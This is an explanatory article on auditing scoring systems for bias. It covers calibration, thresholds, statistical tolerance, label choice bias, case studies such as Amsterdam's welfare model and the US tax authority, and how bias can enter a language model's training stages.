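| Equal scores lead to different final decisions | Human use | An administrative rule or a missed letter intervened | Count how many people each group loses at each step |

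An audit needs to check ranking accuracy because a calibrated score can still be useless. A score that gave everyone in a group the group's average need would be calibrated for that group but could not distinguish its sickest members from its healthiest.

Improving the ranking may not reduce a disparity caused by the threshold. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) argues that precise ranking and scarce places magnify differences between groups. In its child-welfare data, with places for only a small share of cases, 9.1% of one group and 3.2% of the other would be selected. The paper recommends calculating the ratio between these rates for several numbers of places, in case a budget is cut. It also suggests treating everyone above a threshold as equal and drawing lots among them. This would reduce the disparity, but some places would go to people with lower predicted risk.

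Automating the diagnosis is risky because several rows can apply to one system. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an automatic method on artificial patient records with known faults. They made the model rely on misleading features in some runs and flipped about 40% of uninsured patients' labels in others. The method measured how far predictions moved when it changed the suspect features, and compared how much predictions and labels disagreed in each group. It correctly diagnosed all 144 cases that had one fault or none.

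The method could identify only one cause, so when both faults were present, it identified the model in 21 runs and the labels in 27. When the researchers gave it the wrong features to examine, it missed the model's fault in all 48 runs. It reported no material disparity in 36 of these and identified the labels as the cause in the other 12, with no warning of the error. The method also detects only labels that are hard to predict, so it would probably miss a label such as cost.

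### An invented audit

Suppose a housing association owns 40,000 flats and can send repair teams to 4,000 of them each year to look for dangerous defects. Half of its tenants, group A, speak the country's main language at home, and the other half, group B, do not. The association ranks flats by the number of repair requests a model predicts for the next year, and 36% of the visits go to group B.

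The ideal target is the number of dangerous defects, and the label is the number of repair requests. The association has records of requests for every flat but none of defects, so it inspects a random sample. The sample includes 200 flats from each group with scores close to the threshold of 4.0 predicted requests.

| Average for flats with a score of about 4.0 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair requests the following year | 4.0 | 4.4 |
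| Dangerous defects | 2.0 | 3.0 |

At the same score, group B's tenants make 10% more requests than group A's, which suggests a problem with the model, its features or the sample. But their flats have 50% more defects, so there is probably a problem with the label too. The direct comparison confirms this, because in flats with two defects, tenants in A make 4.0 requests and tenants in B make 2.9. At that rate, a flat in B with 4.0 requests would have about 2.7 defects. The label therefore accounts for roughly 0.7 of the one extra defect in B's flats, and the model's underprediction of requests accounts for the other 0.3.

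The association then tries several changes, using part of the random sample for training and the rest for testing.

| Version | Extra defects in B at the threshold | B's share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1.0 | 36% |
| More records from B | 1.0 | 36% |
| More flexible model | 1.0 | 36% |
| New feature: requests made in person | 0.7 | 41% |
| New label: defects | 0.2 | 51% |
| New feature and new label | 0.0 | 55% |

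More records and a more flexible model make no difference, so the underprediction must come from the features. Tenants in B often request repairs at an office instead of online. The label counted these office requests, but the model's features left out earlier ones. Adding them reduces the gap by 0.3, changing the label reduces it by 0.8, and doing both reduces it by 1.0, so the share attributed to each depends slightly on which change is made first.

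In the final version, group B gets 55% of the visits even though flats with the same score have the same number of defects. This may be because flats in B have more dangerous defects, averaging 0.9 in the random sample compared with 0.7 in A. Before calling this a difference in base rates, the association should check that inspectors did not look harder in B's flats, for example by having someone else judge photographs without knowing who lives there.

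The remaining problem is that appointment letters go out only in the main language, and the teams get into 90% of the selected flats in A but only 70% of those in B. Group B therefore makes up 55% of selected flats but only 49% of completed visits. Translating the letters could fix this, but retraining the model could not.

### Chance and tolerance

The inspections covered only some of the flats, so part of each measured gap could be due to chance. If the number of defects has a standard deviation of 2 in each group, the gap between two samples of 200 has a standard error of 0.2. The association also has to decide how large a gap it will tolerate, because hardly any system has a gap of exactly zero. Let g be the measured gap, s its standard error and t the tolerance. At the usual 5% level,

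- the gap exceeds the tolerance if g − 1.645s > t
- the gap is within the tolerance if g + 1.645s < t
- otherwise the audit has not settled the question.

With a tolerance of 0.5 defects, the current model fails because its gap is very likely at least 0.67. The version with both changes passes because its gap is very likely below 0.33. The version with only the new label has a measured gap of 0.2, but the true gap could be as large as 0.53, so the association would need more inspections to pass it.

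Some procedures omit the middle condition. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair if the confidence interval for each group's gap includes zero. Small samples give wide intervals, so an organisation could get a biased model certified by collecting very little data.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. They apply the test to 2,174 Black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend. The share who did reoffend was higher among the Black defendants, by at least 2.51 percentage points at 90% confidence. This establishes a violation of a 1-point tolerance but not of a 3-point one, and an auditor cannot determine from the data which tolerance is right.

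They also distinguish between certifying a violation, where a false accusation is a serious harm, and screening for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse. In one simulation, all 26 groups had gaps exactly equal to the tolerance, so any accusation was false. The certification test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, while the most sensitive screening test did so in 90%. A flag from a screening test is therefore a reason to collect more data before accusing anyone.

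A test may be unable to detect bias against a small group. If a system rejects half of all applicants, four people from one group would all be rejected by chance one time in 16. That is above the 5% threshold for significance, so even if all four were rejected, the test would not count it as evidence of bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how high the rejection rate must be for a test to detect a disparity in groups of different sizes. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

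Before running an audit, an investigator can estimate the smallest gap it is likely to find. For a gap in error rates, Roy and colleagues use the formula

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is a typical rate and n is the number of people in the smallest group who had the outcome. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the 5% level. If p is 30% and n is 30, the smallest detectable gap is 33 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,300 people with the outcome in the smallest group, and many more people overall if the outcome is rare. In their artificial data, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points but was not significant for any of 16 diseases. With a detection limit of 33 points, this does not show that the model treated age groups equally.

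When a group is too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating the question as unresolved and examining how the system makes decisions, including its features and documented practice. Investigators can also collect more data or combine similar groups, although combining them can hide a problem that affects only one group.

Results near the tolerance can depend on how a computer does its arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated audits of the same models with different numerical settings. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval included the 5-point tolerance, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. An audit report should therefore give the interval as well as the verdict.

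### What each level of access permits

| Access | Possible tests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or decisions only | Selection rates, average scores, correspondence tests | Whether a gap reflects any error |
| Outcomes as well | Calibration and error rates for any outcome in the data | Which part of the system causes the errors |
| Training data and objective as well | Retraining with one part changed | Anything nobody recorded, such as needs that never reached a clinic |

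An auditor who can see only a system's outputs still needs to know who it is used on. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, develop a method for estimating gaps in average output between groups by sending a model carefully chosen cases. The gap depends on how common each kind of case is, so the method requires a pool of realistic cases. Ajarra and Basu also consider owners who change their model's answers during an audit to hide unfairness.

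*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) gives examples of audits done with limited access. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only tables of correct and incorrect decisions by group for the tax administration's childcare benefits model. The tables were enough to establish a disparity and later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings, but nobody could retrain a model from them. The French organisation La Quadrature du Net knew what the family allowance fund's fraud model was optimised for but had no real data or access to the model, so it built a replica and tested it on invented people.

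An organisation can state in one sentence what label its model was trained to predict, without releasing any personal data. This is often the most useful thing it can tell an auditor, who cannot detect label choice bias without knowing the label.

Zaccour and colleagues also simulated audits to see how poor data affects the results. When the true gap in selection rates was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the wrong direction, as did 25% of samples of 500. Part of this variation came from training a new model for each run, so an audit of one fixed model should be somewhat more reliable. Adding random noise to group totals to protect privacy did little harm when the totals covered more than 5,000 people. An auditor may therefore get a better measure of a gap from accurate totals for many people than from detailed records for a few, but cannot use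 totals to check a different target.

Many organisations do not record race or other protected characteristics. The Playbook suggests estimating race from surnames and addresses, which works better for groups than for individuals. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, instead use an unsupervised tool, which looks for patterns without data on which group anyone belongs to. Someone still has to check whether the people it singles out share a protected characteristic.

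### Three public-sector audits

Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and shelved it in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an eight-month analysis of what went wrong. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them tables of results. Guo and Geiger (2025) covered the case for MIT Technology Review in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

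The model used 15 features, none of which was gender or nationality. The original version produced these results:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

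The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. The last row is more useful for finding the source of the gap. Flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, so this row shows no sign that the model exaggerated their risk relative to the label. The figures also imply that officials considered about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones worth investigating.

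The main possible causes are therefore the label and the base rates. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation, and it had trained the model on past investigations, in which caseworkers might have judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly. The tables alone cannot show which explanation is right, but officials could have tested this by reassessing a random sample of applications with all signs of nationality removed.

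The city instead reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the rest. It did the opposite among other applications. In tests, this removed most of the gap in wrongful flags. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed its bias analysis as an advantage of the new approach. But when the city used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men.

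The reweighted model had done well in testing, so the reweighting alone cannot explain the reversal. The applicants were different, and so were the conditions, because the earlier checks had no consequences for the people flagged. Chance may also have played a part, since the period was only three months. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A low threshold would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the gap changed direction. Having the same officials assess old and new applications, without knowing which were which, would show whether the applicants or the officials' standards had changed.

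The audit of the US tax authority, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, got much closer to a cause, because Elzayn and colleagues could use random tax audits and retraining to test the effect of changing only the model's target. They then tested other explanations and found no evidence that differences in reported income, household composition or the use of tax preparers accounted for much of the gap among people claiming the low-income credit. The way staff used the model was also unlikely to explain the gap, because these claimants were selected largely automatically.

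*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national child-welfare model in southern South America. The international institution that funded the model requested the audit, which gave the auditors unusually broad access to data. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

The model was meant to find children whose rights were at risk. The auditors checked its scores against a narrower outcome, whether children were separated from their families, and recommended that the system's stated goals match the choices made in its data. At the threshold in use, the model missed roughly one in four of the children who were separated, which a general measure of accuracy did not show. Predicted risk was much higher for teenagers (a disparity ratio of 1.8) than for children under four (0.77). These ratios do not show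 whether the model was unfair to either age group, because they do not compare predictions with outcomes. A calibration check by age would be the next step.

### Locating a bias in a language model's training

Developers build a language model in stages, so an auditor with access to the model at each stage can look for the one where a bias appears. The base model first learns to predict text. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, then tune it with a *reward model*, which is trained on people's judgements to score answers. These scores serve as the label, since the final model learns to produce answers that score highly.

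One common method of tuning also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Let P₀(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x before tuning, P(y | x) the probability afterwards, r(x, y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. If tuning finds the best balance between reward and penalty, then for any two answers y₁ and y₂,

log[P(y₁ | x) / P(y₂ | x)] = log[P₀(y₁ | x) / P₀(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β

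An auditor can calculate each term for two versions of a question that differ only in signs of gender. Suppose an employer asks a model whether to interview or reject an applicant. Before tuning, the model recommends an interview for 60% of men and 55% of women with identical CVs. The reward model scores the two answers equally for men, but for women it scores "interview" 0.04 lower than "reject", and β is 0.1.

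The formula predicts that the tuned model will still recommend interviews for 60% of men but only 45% of women. The gap in log-odds is about 0.6, of which 0.2 existed before tuning and 0.4 comes from the reward model. If the tuned model actually recommends interviews for 40% of women, the additional 0.2 comes from something else in the tuning, such as stopping it before it reached the best balance.

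The auditor can then apply the earlier sequence to the reward model. If the people who judged the answers also preferred to reject women with the same CVs as men, their judgements are biased labels. If they treated both versions of a CV alike, the reward model may be using gender in place of missing information, as the admissions model seemed to. Comparing the base model with the version trained on example answers can show whether the gap before tuning came from the original text or from the examples. Someone who can only query the finished model would see 60% and 40%, but couldn't tell how much of the difference came from each stage.

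## Auditing when the ideal target is never recorded

An auditor with full access to a model and its training data may still have no record of the ideal target. In answer to a question about automated checks, Obermeyer and colleagues write in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that "no basic checks" will show that an algorithm is predicting the wrong thing. By basic checks they mean comparing groups on how well the data represents them and how accurately the model predicts its label for them.

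Researchers have since developed more ambitious methods that look for label bias without data on the true outcome. All of them need a substitute for it, which may be a second label, outside research, or patterns in the labels themselves.

### Comparing several imperfect labels

A hospital with no record of need may have several imperfect labels for it, such as spending, diagnoses and blood tests. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl, 2024) works out what an auditor can learn from each label, given a causal diagram of which variables affect which. The auditor decides whether each label is a cause or an effect of the ideal target, and whether group membership distorts the link between them. The auditor then checks whether the score is calibrated for each group, using a label whose link to the target is undistorted.

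Diagnoses, for example, are an effect of illness, and they are an unbiased label for it if equally ill people are equally likely to be diagnosed, whatever their group. A score calibrated by group for illness will then be calibrated for diagnoses too. So if people from different groups have the same score but different rates of diagnosis, they must also differ in illness.

Passing this check proves less, because random error in a label can hide a real difference. Suppose 40% of group A and 60% of group B are ill at a certain score. If the label marks 70% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, it marks 34% of A and 46% of B, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If it marks 55% of ill people and 45% of healthy people, the gap is only 2 points, and a small audit would probably miss it.

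The logic reverses when the label is a cause of the ideal target, as high blood pressure is a cause of strokes. If people with the same blood pressure have the same chance of a stroke in both groups, a score calibrated for blood pressure is also calibrated for strokes. But a score that is miscalibrated for blood pressure may still be calibrated for strokes. Both results assume that the model's inputs are related to the effect only through the cause.

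Mhasawade and colleagues tried the method on the artificial records from the hospital study, treating spending as a biased label and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. They trained a model on spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients had higher spending than Black patients but fewer chronic conditions. Adding race to the inputs made spending equal at that percentile but widened the gap in conditions, so a developer who trusted spending would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

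An auditor cannot use the method to determine which label is unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in the field, and say it is unclear whether anyone can identify a biased label without an unbiased one to compare it with. Agreement between labels does not show that they are unbiased, because they may share the same bias. Spending and the number of clinic visits, for instance, both understate the needs of people who cannot get to a clinic.

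### Modelling how the label goes wrong

If every available label is biased, an auditor may still know something about how the bias arises. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) build this knowledge into a *measurement model*, a set of equations for how the true outcome produces the label. Because the model is Bayesian, its users first state what they believe about each unknown quantity as a range of more and less likely values, and the data then narrows that range where it can.

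Their main example predicts diabetes from survey data in which the label is whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease. Each person has an underlying severity u, which depends on features such as age and weight. The model assumes that

- a person has diabetes if u ≥ 0
- a person has a diagnosis if u ≥ t + e

Here t is the extra severity it takes to get a diagnosis, and it differs between insured and uninsured people. The term e is a small personal variation, such as reluctance to see a doctor. In the model, nobody has a false diagnosis.

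The survey's diagnoses cannot determine t, because a low rate of diagnosis among uninsured people could mean either that fewer of them have diabetes or that doctors miss more cases. The researchers therefore took t from earlier work, which estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes have no diagnosis, compared with 16% of those with insurance. At those rates, if 10% of each group had a diagnosis, the true rates of diabetes would be 10 / 0.71 = 14.1% among the uninsured and 10 / 0.84 = 11.9% among the insured.

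The survey also included blood tests, which the researchers held back to check the results. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk for both groups. Adding insurance status as an input made such a model's predictions worse, because it learned that uninsured people get fewer diagnoses. The measurement model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests.

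The method worked because good estimates of the missed cases already existed. The researchers also tested it on simulated arrests and offending. When they gave the model roughly correct values for the quantities that the data could not determine, it did nearly as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. But its errors varied systematically with how heavily police patrolled a neighbourhood when they gave it the wrong relationship between policing and offending. Mikhaeil and colleagues concede that the real relationship is "virtually impossible to quantify". In such cases they recommend a *sensitivity analysis*, which means trying a range of values and reporting how much the predictions change.

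### How much error would reverse the conclusion

An auditor can apply the same idea to the audit's own finding. Suppose people in groups A and B have the same score, and the auditor compares them on an imperfect measure of the ideal target. Because the measure equals the ideal target plus measurement error,

true gap = recorded gap − difference in measurement error

with every term calculated as B minus A. The conclusion flips when the difference in measurement error has the same sign as the recorded gap and is larger.

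The hospital study's main finding is hard to overturn. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had, on average, one more recorded chronic condition than White patients. Gaps in the records could reverse this only if they hid over one more condition per White patient than per Black patient. That is unlikely, because Black patients saw doctors less often and so had fewer chances to be diagnosed.

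Other findings could easily change if unrecorded cases were counted. In a hypothetical audit of a diabetes score, group A is insured and group B is not. Among people with the same score, 20% of A and 18% of B have a diagnosis, so the auditor concludes that B is slightly healthier than its score suggests. But if doctors have diagnosed 84% of the cases in A, the true rate there is 23.8%, and whether B's true rate is lower depends on what share of its cases doctors have found.

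| Share of B's cases with a diagnosis | True rate in B | Difference in measurement error | True gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 21.4% | +0.4 | −2.4 |
| 80% | 22.5% | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| 75.6% | 23.8% | −2.0 | 0 |
| 71% | 25.4% | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| 65% | 27.7% | −5.9 | +3.9 |

The auditor's conclusion reverses if doctors have diagnosed fewer than 75.6% of B's cases. The published estimate for uninsured people is 71%, so the conclusion is probably wrong and B is probably sicker than A at the same score.

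A larger audit would not have prevented the mistake. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% interval for the recorded gap runs from −3.1 to −0.9 points, which looks like firm evidence that B is healthier. Correcting for missed cases moves the interval to between 0.1 and 3.0 points. But this correction still treats the 84% and 71% as exact, and they are averages for everyone with diabetes. The auditor needs the figures for people near this score, who may have more obvious symptoms and be missed less often.

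When nobody knows how label errors are distributed, an auditor can still test how much such errors would change the result. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels for already trained models and recalculated each group's calibration error. In an income prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. In every dataset, the smallest group's calibration error changed more than the largest group's, partly because random flips average out less in a small group.

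This test measures how fragile a finding is but gives little information about the direction of any bias. If a share f of the labels in both groups is wrong at random, a gap in recorded outcome rates shrinks on average to (1 − 2f) times its true size. With 10% of labels wrong, a 10-point gap shrinks to 8 points but does not reverse. Errors concentrated in one group can reverse it, as in the diabetes example. An auditor who suspects label bias should therefore flip labels in one group and one direction at a time.

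Adebayo and colleagues also rank training labels by how much changing each one would alter a group's calibration error, so that a person can recheck the most influential. Among the 50 top-ranked labels, this method found deliberately flipped ones 10–40% more effectively than the alternatives they tried. But the ranking relies on correct test labels, and if those have the same bias as the training labels, it could lead the reviewer to the wrong cases.

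### Looking for suspicious labels

A different approach searches for individual labels that look wrong. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, apply it to images in which people have outlined an object, such as a face or a skin lesion. The method needs the images, the outlines and each image's group:

1. Divide the images into five parts, train a model on four of them, and use it to predict which pixels in the fifth belong to the object. Repeat this until every image has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
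2. Flag the pixels where the model confidently disagrees with the outline. The cut-off for confidence is the model's average confidence on pixels that already have that label.
3. Divide the number of flagged pixels by the size of the object, and compare the average between groups.
4. Check whether the flagged outlines are mostly too large or too small.

In a test on 30,000 pictures of faces, the researchers shrank some of the outlines of women's faces and left the men's unchanged. The suspected error rate for women was 3.1% with no outlines shrunk, 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half. For men it stayed at about 3%. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

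An ordinary accuracy check did much worse. As the share of altered outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in accuracy between men and women appeared to fall from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the altered outlines, but it rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the originals.

However, the warning weakened when the researchers altered every woman's outline. A model trained only on shrunken outlines of women learns to predict shrunken outlines, so its predictions differ less from the labels. The method depends on finding labels that break a pattern, and an error in every label is part of the pattern. Cost has this problem as a measure of need, because every patient's need is labelled with a cost.

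The method can also raise a false alarm. In a set of skin lesion photographs, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers changed anything. The annotators may have drawn less accurate outlines on darker skin, or the lesions may be harder for a model to detect there. Parikh and colleagues therefore describe their results as indicators of possible label bias.

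Ceccon and colleagues propose a summary for whole datasets, which they call the Data Bias Profile. It has one measure for each of three problems. Underrepresentation is the difference between the groups' shares of the data. The strength of proxy features is how well a model can predict group membership from the other inputs. For label bias, they train a model on the labels and test how well it ranks people with the outcome above people without it. Their *Separation Difference* is the average of two gaps:

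- how well the model ranks people within A, minus how well it ranks people within B
- how often someone in A with the outcome ranks above someone in B without it, minus how often someone in B with the outcome ranks above someone in A without it

The Separation Difference rests on the idea that false labels make a group harder to rank. When the researchers flipped a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, the metric rose in nearly all their datasets, although the rise was barely noticeable in the COMPAS data. The metric stayed fairly stable when they removed people from the data or added proxy features.

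A high Separation Difference does not show that data have been tampered with, even if tampering raises it. Suppose half of group A has an 80% chance of the outcome and half has a 40% chance, while the chances in group B are 60% and 20%. Every label is accurate, and the model predicts these chances exactly. It ranks people equally well within each group, so the within-group gap is 0. But someone in A with the outcome ranks above someone in B without it 89% of the time, while someone in B with the outcome ranks above someone in A without it only 56% of the time, a gap of 0.33. The Separation Difference is the average of the two gaps, about 0.16, and it is above zero only because the groups' base rates differ.

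Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that differ. They also give no threshold above which a value is too high. The profile is more useful for comparing datasets or choosing what to investigate. For example, it showed strong proxies and apparent label bias in census data on income by marital status. Removing the input most closely related to marital status greatly reduced unfairness in that data, but the same step did little in employment data with weak proxies.

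### Establishing the truth for a sample

Sometimes the ideal target is missing from the records, but someone could find it out with extra work. A blood test can show whether a person has diabetes, and an experienced nurse can assess how much help a patient needs. An auditor who collects these assessments for a well-chosen *validation sample* can measure the label's errors instead of making assumptions about them.

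*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how a careless check can miss a model's errors. Farahat had a language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, then used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. The usual check is to read some of the advertisements labelled remote and count how many really are. The share that are, called precision, was about 95%. But the model had missed 55% of the jobs that employers marked as remote. The estimated pay gap was about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction.

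The missed jobs also differed from the ones the model caught. It caught remote jobs when a short advertisement mentioned remote work near the top, and missed them when a long advertisement mentioned it only once. Longer advertisements tended to be for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared.

He uses his label to explain differences in pay, while in a fairness audit the label is the outcome and group membership is the explanatory variable. An auditor therefore can't infer anything about fairness from the size of his bias, or from his finding that missed cases mattered more than false ones. But precision doesn't account for missed cases in either setting. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people with the same score, and 200 of those people in each group need help.

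| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Need help | 200 | 200 |
| Labelled as needing help | 168 | 105 |
| Correctly labelled as needing help | 160 | 100 |
| Precision | 95% | 95% |
| Missed | 20% | 50% |

The label is equally precise in both groups, but it makes need look much more common in A. An auditor who examined only the people labelled as needing help would overlook the 100 people in B who needed help but were not labelled.

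An auditor can adapt Farahat's procedure to avoid this. The auditor divides people by group, score and label, then samples from every combination, including people whom the label marks as not needing help. Two assessors judge each case separately, following a written rule, without seeing the label or the person's group. If they cannot settle a case, the auditor calculates the result both ways. Hiding the group matters because expectations can affect judgement. In Farahat's study, a reader who could see salaries seemed more inclined to classify well-paid jobs as remote, though the evidence was not conclusive.

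The auditor then corrects the label's average for each group:

estimated rate = average label + (1/N) × Σ (truth − label) / π

N is the number of people in the group, the sum covers everyone the assessors checked, and π is each person's chance of being checked. If the assessors check a fifth of B, they examine 21 people with a positive label and find one who does not need help. They also examine 179 people with a negative label and find 20 who do. Each mislabelled person they find represents five in the group, so the estimate is 105 − 5 + 100 = 200 people in need, which is correct. The correction works on average for any pattern of label errors, because the assessors measure those errors directly.

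Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing checks among parts of a sample, is more efficient than checking a fifth of everyone. The number of checks in each part is proportional to its size multiplied by how much the errors vary within it. For 200 checks in B, this means about 15 people with a positive label and 185 with a negative one, nearly the opposite of a precision check. Since nobody knows the error rates in advance, Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 cases to estimate them.

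The sample is only as reliable as the evidence the assessors use. When Farahat compared the model's labels with the employers' own remote-work field, 86% of the apparent false positives were remote according to the advertisement, but the employer had not ticked the box. Of the jobs the model appeared to miss, about half had advertisements with no information about where the work took place, so reading them more carefully would not have shown whether the jobs were remote. Similarly, assessors who only reread medical records cannot find an illness that no doctor recorded.

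### Unequal recording and wrong targets

These methods differ in what someone has to add to the data, and this largely determines which kind of label bias they can find.

| Method | What someone must add | Unequal recording of the right thing | Wrong thing recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing labels | A label known to be unbiased | Can find it | Can find it, if the unbiased label reflects the ideal target |
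| Measurement model | How the label errs in each group | Can correct for it | Can correct for it, if the link to the ideal target is known |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range of errors | Shows how much would change the conclusion | The same, if the errors are measured from the ideal target |
| Random label flips | Nothing | Shows only how fragile the result is | Cannot find it |
| Suspicious labels | Nothing | Can find it, if enough of the labels are right | Cannot find it |
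| Separation Difference | Nothing | Can suggest it, but confuses it with base rates | Cannot find it |
| Validation sample | The truth for some people | Can find it | Can find it, if the assessors judge the ideal target |

The search for suspicious labels shows that an automated check can detect some label bias without the true outcome. But the Playbook's claim holds for label choice bias, even with sophisticated checks, because every method that can find a wrong target needs someone to specify the right one. For example, assessors who check whether a hospital recorded each patient's costs correctly will find no problem with using cost as a label, however large their sample, but assessors who judge how much care each patient needs may find a serious problem.

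A better algorithm could not remove this requirement. Whether the US tax authority should have looked for overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax depends on its aim, and nobody can work out what that aim should have been from tax returns and audit results alone.

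## Who decides what the right target is

Whoever sets the aim of a scoring system also determines what counts as label bias. Developers, hospitals, insurers and the public may want different things from the same score. Rambachan and colleagues offer two accounts of what went wrong with the health-risk score that predicted cost, and only one account involves someone making a mistake.

### Carelessness or conflict

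In one account, everyone wanted the score to find sick patients, and the developers used cost only as a convenient stand-in. In the other, profit-seeking hospitals and insurers really wanted to predict cost, so the label suited their purpose but not the public's.

A careless developer should be willing to change the label after learning of the problem, whereas a company that wants to predict cost will keep the label unless someone gives it a reason to change. Rambachan and colleagues treat the conflict as a problem of regulation. In their model, a regulator's only power is to ban certain inputs. If companies must disclose their training data and procedure, the regulator does best to let them use any input that helps predict the outcome of interest.

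A statistical test can make one account slightly more plausible, but it cannot show which is true, because both imply the same label, predictions and racial gap. When researchers retrained the model at the hospital, training on avoidable cost worked better for finding the spending that such programmes can prevent. An insurer that had thought carefully about saving money might have chosen that label, so the result slightly favours carelessness as the explanation.

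Documents would be better evidence. Design notes might list the labels the developers considered and why they rejected them, and a contract might promise a hospital lower spending or better care. Sales material can be ambiguous. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Optum, which sold the score, has a "sell sheet" that lists "cost, risk and quality", which fits either account.

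Conduct can also help distinguish the two accounts. The manufacturer worked with the researchers to test a label that included health, as a developer that had chosen the original label carelessly might. But it did so only after outsiders had found the problem, and its parent company publicly defended the score as a good predictor of cost. Both accounts could be partly true if the seller wanted to predict cost and the hospitals that bought the score thought it measured need.

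### How a vague goal becomes a label

Both accounts assume that someone chose the label deliberately. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, show how a label can instead emerge from a series of practical compromises. One of them worked for six months in 2017 on the data science team of a large US company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a loan but had poor credit or little credit history. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

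1. Some staff thought quality depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the team planned to predict each dealer's decisions. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp.
3. Credit scores strongly affect approval, so the team decided to predict those. It had scores for only about a tenth of the leads, as ranges that differed between suppliers.
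4. Market research suggested that approval was much more likely above a score of 500. The label became whether a person's score was above 500.

The models could barely do better than a coin flip for people near 500, and the company halted the project.

Each step made practical sense, but the choice of label would have affected who reached a dealer. A model trained on dealers' decisions would have given most people some chance, but it would also have repeated any prejudice in those decisions. The credit threshold would have excluded everyone below 500, including people whom some dealers would have financed, but it might also have led dealers to customers they had previously overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not consider either label clearly fairer, and the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice.

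One analyst blamed the failure on a "selection-bias problem", because nearly all of CarCorp's customers had bad credit, for many different reasons. But these were the people the company wanted to score, so this was not selection bias in the statistical sense. The available features contained too little information about who was above 500. By then the analyst was treating the threshold as the goal, although the company had started with a different goal.

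This was a single project that never launched, so it cannot show how the choice affected borrowers, but Passi and Barocas saw similar compromises in other projects at the company. An investigator looking for the moment when someone chose cost over health may therefore find only a series of small decisions.

In other cases the commercial aim is obvious. Passi and Barocas describe US universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university can give one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, or split the money into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students who each pay the remaining $15,000. Over four years, the second option brings in $240,000. Better data would only help the university find more of these wealthier students.

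### Is the mismatch built in?

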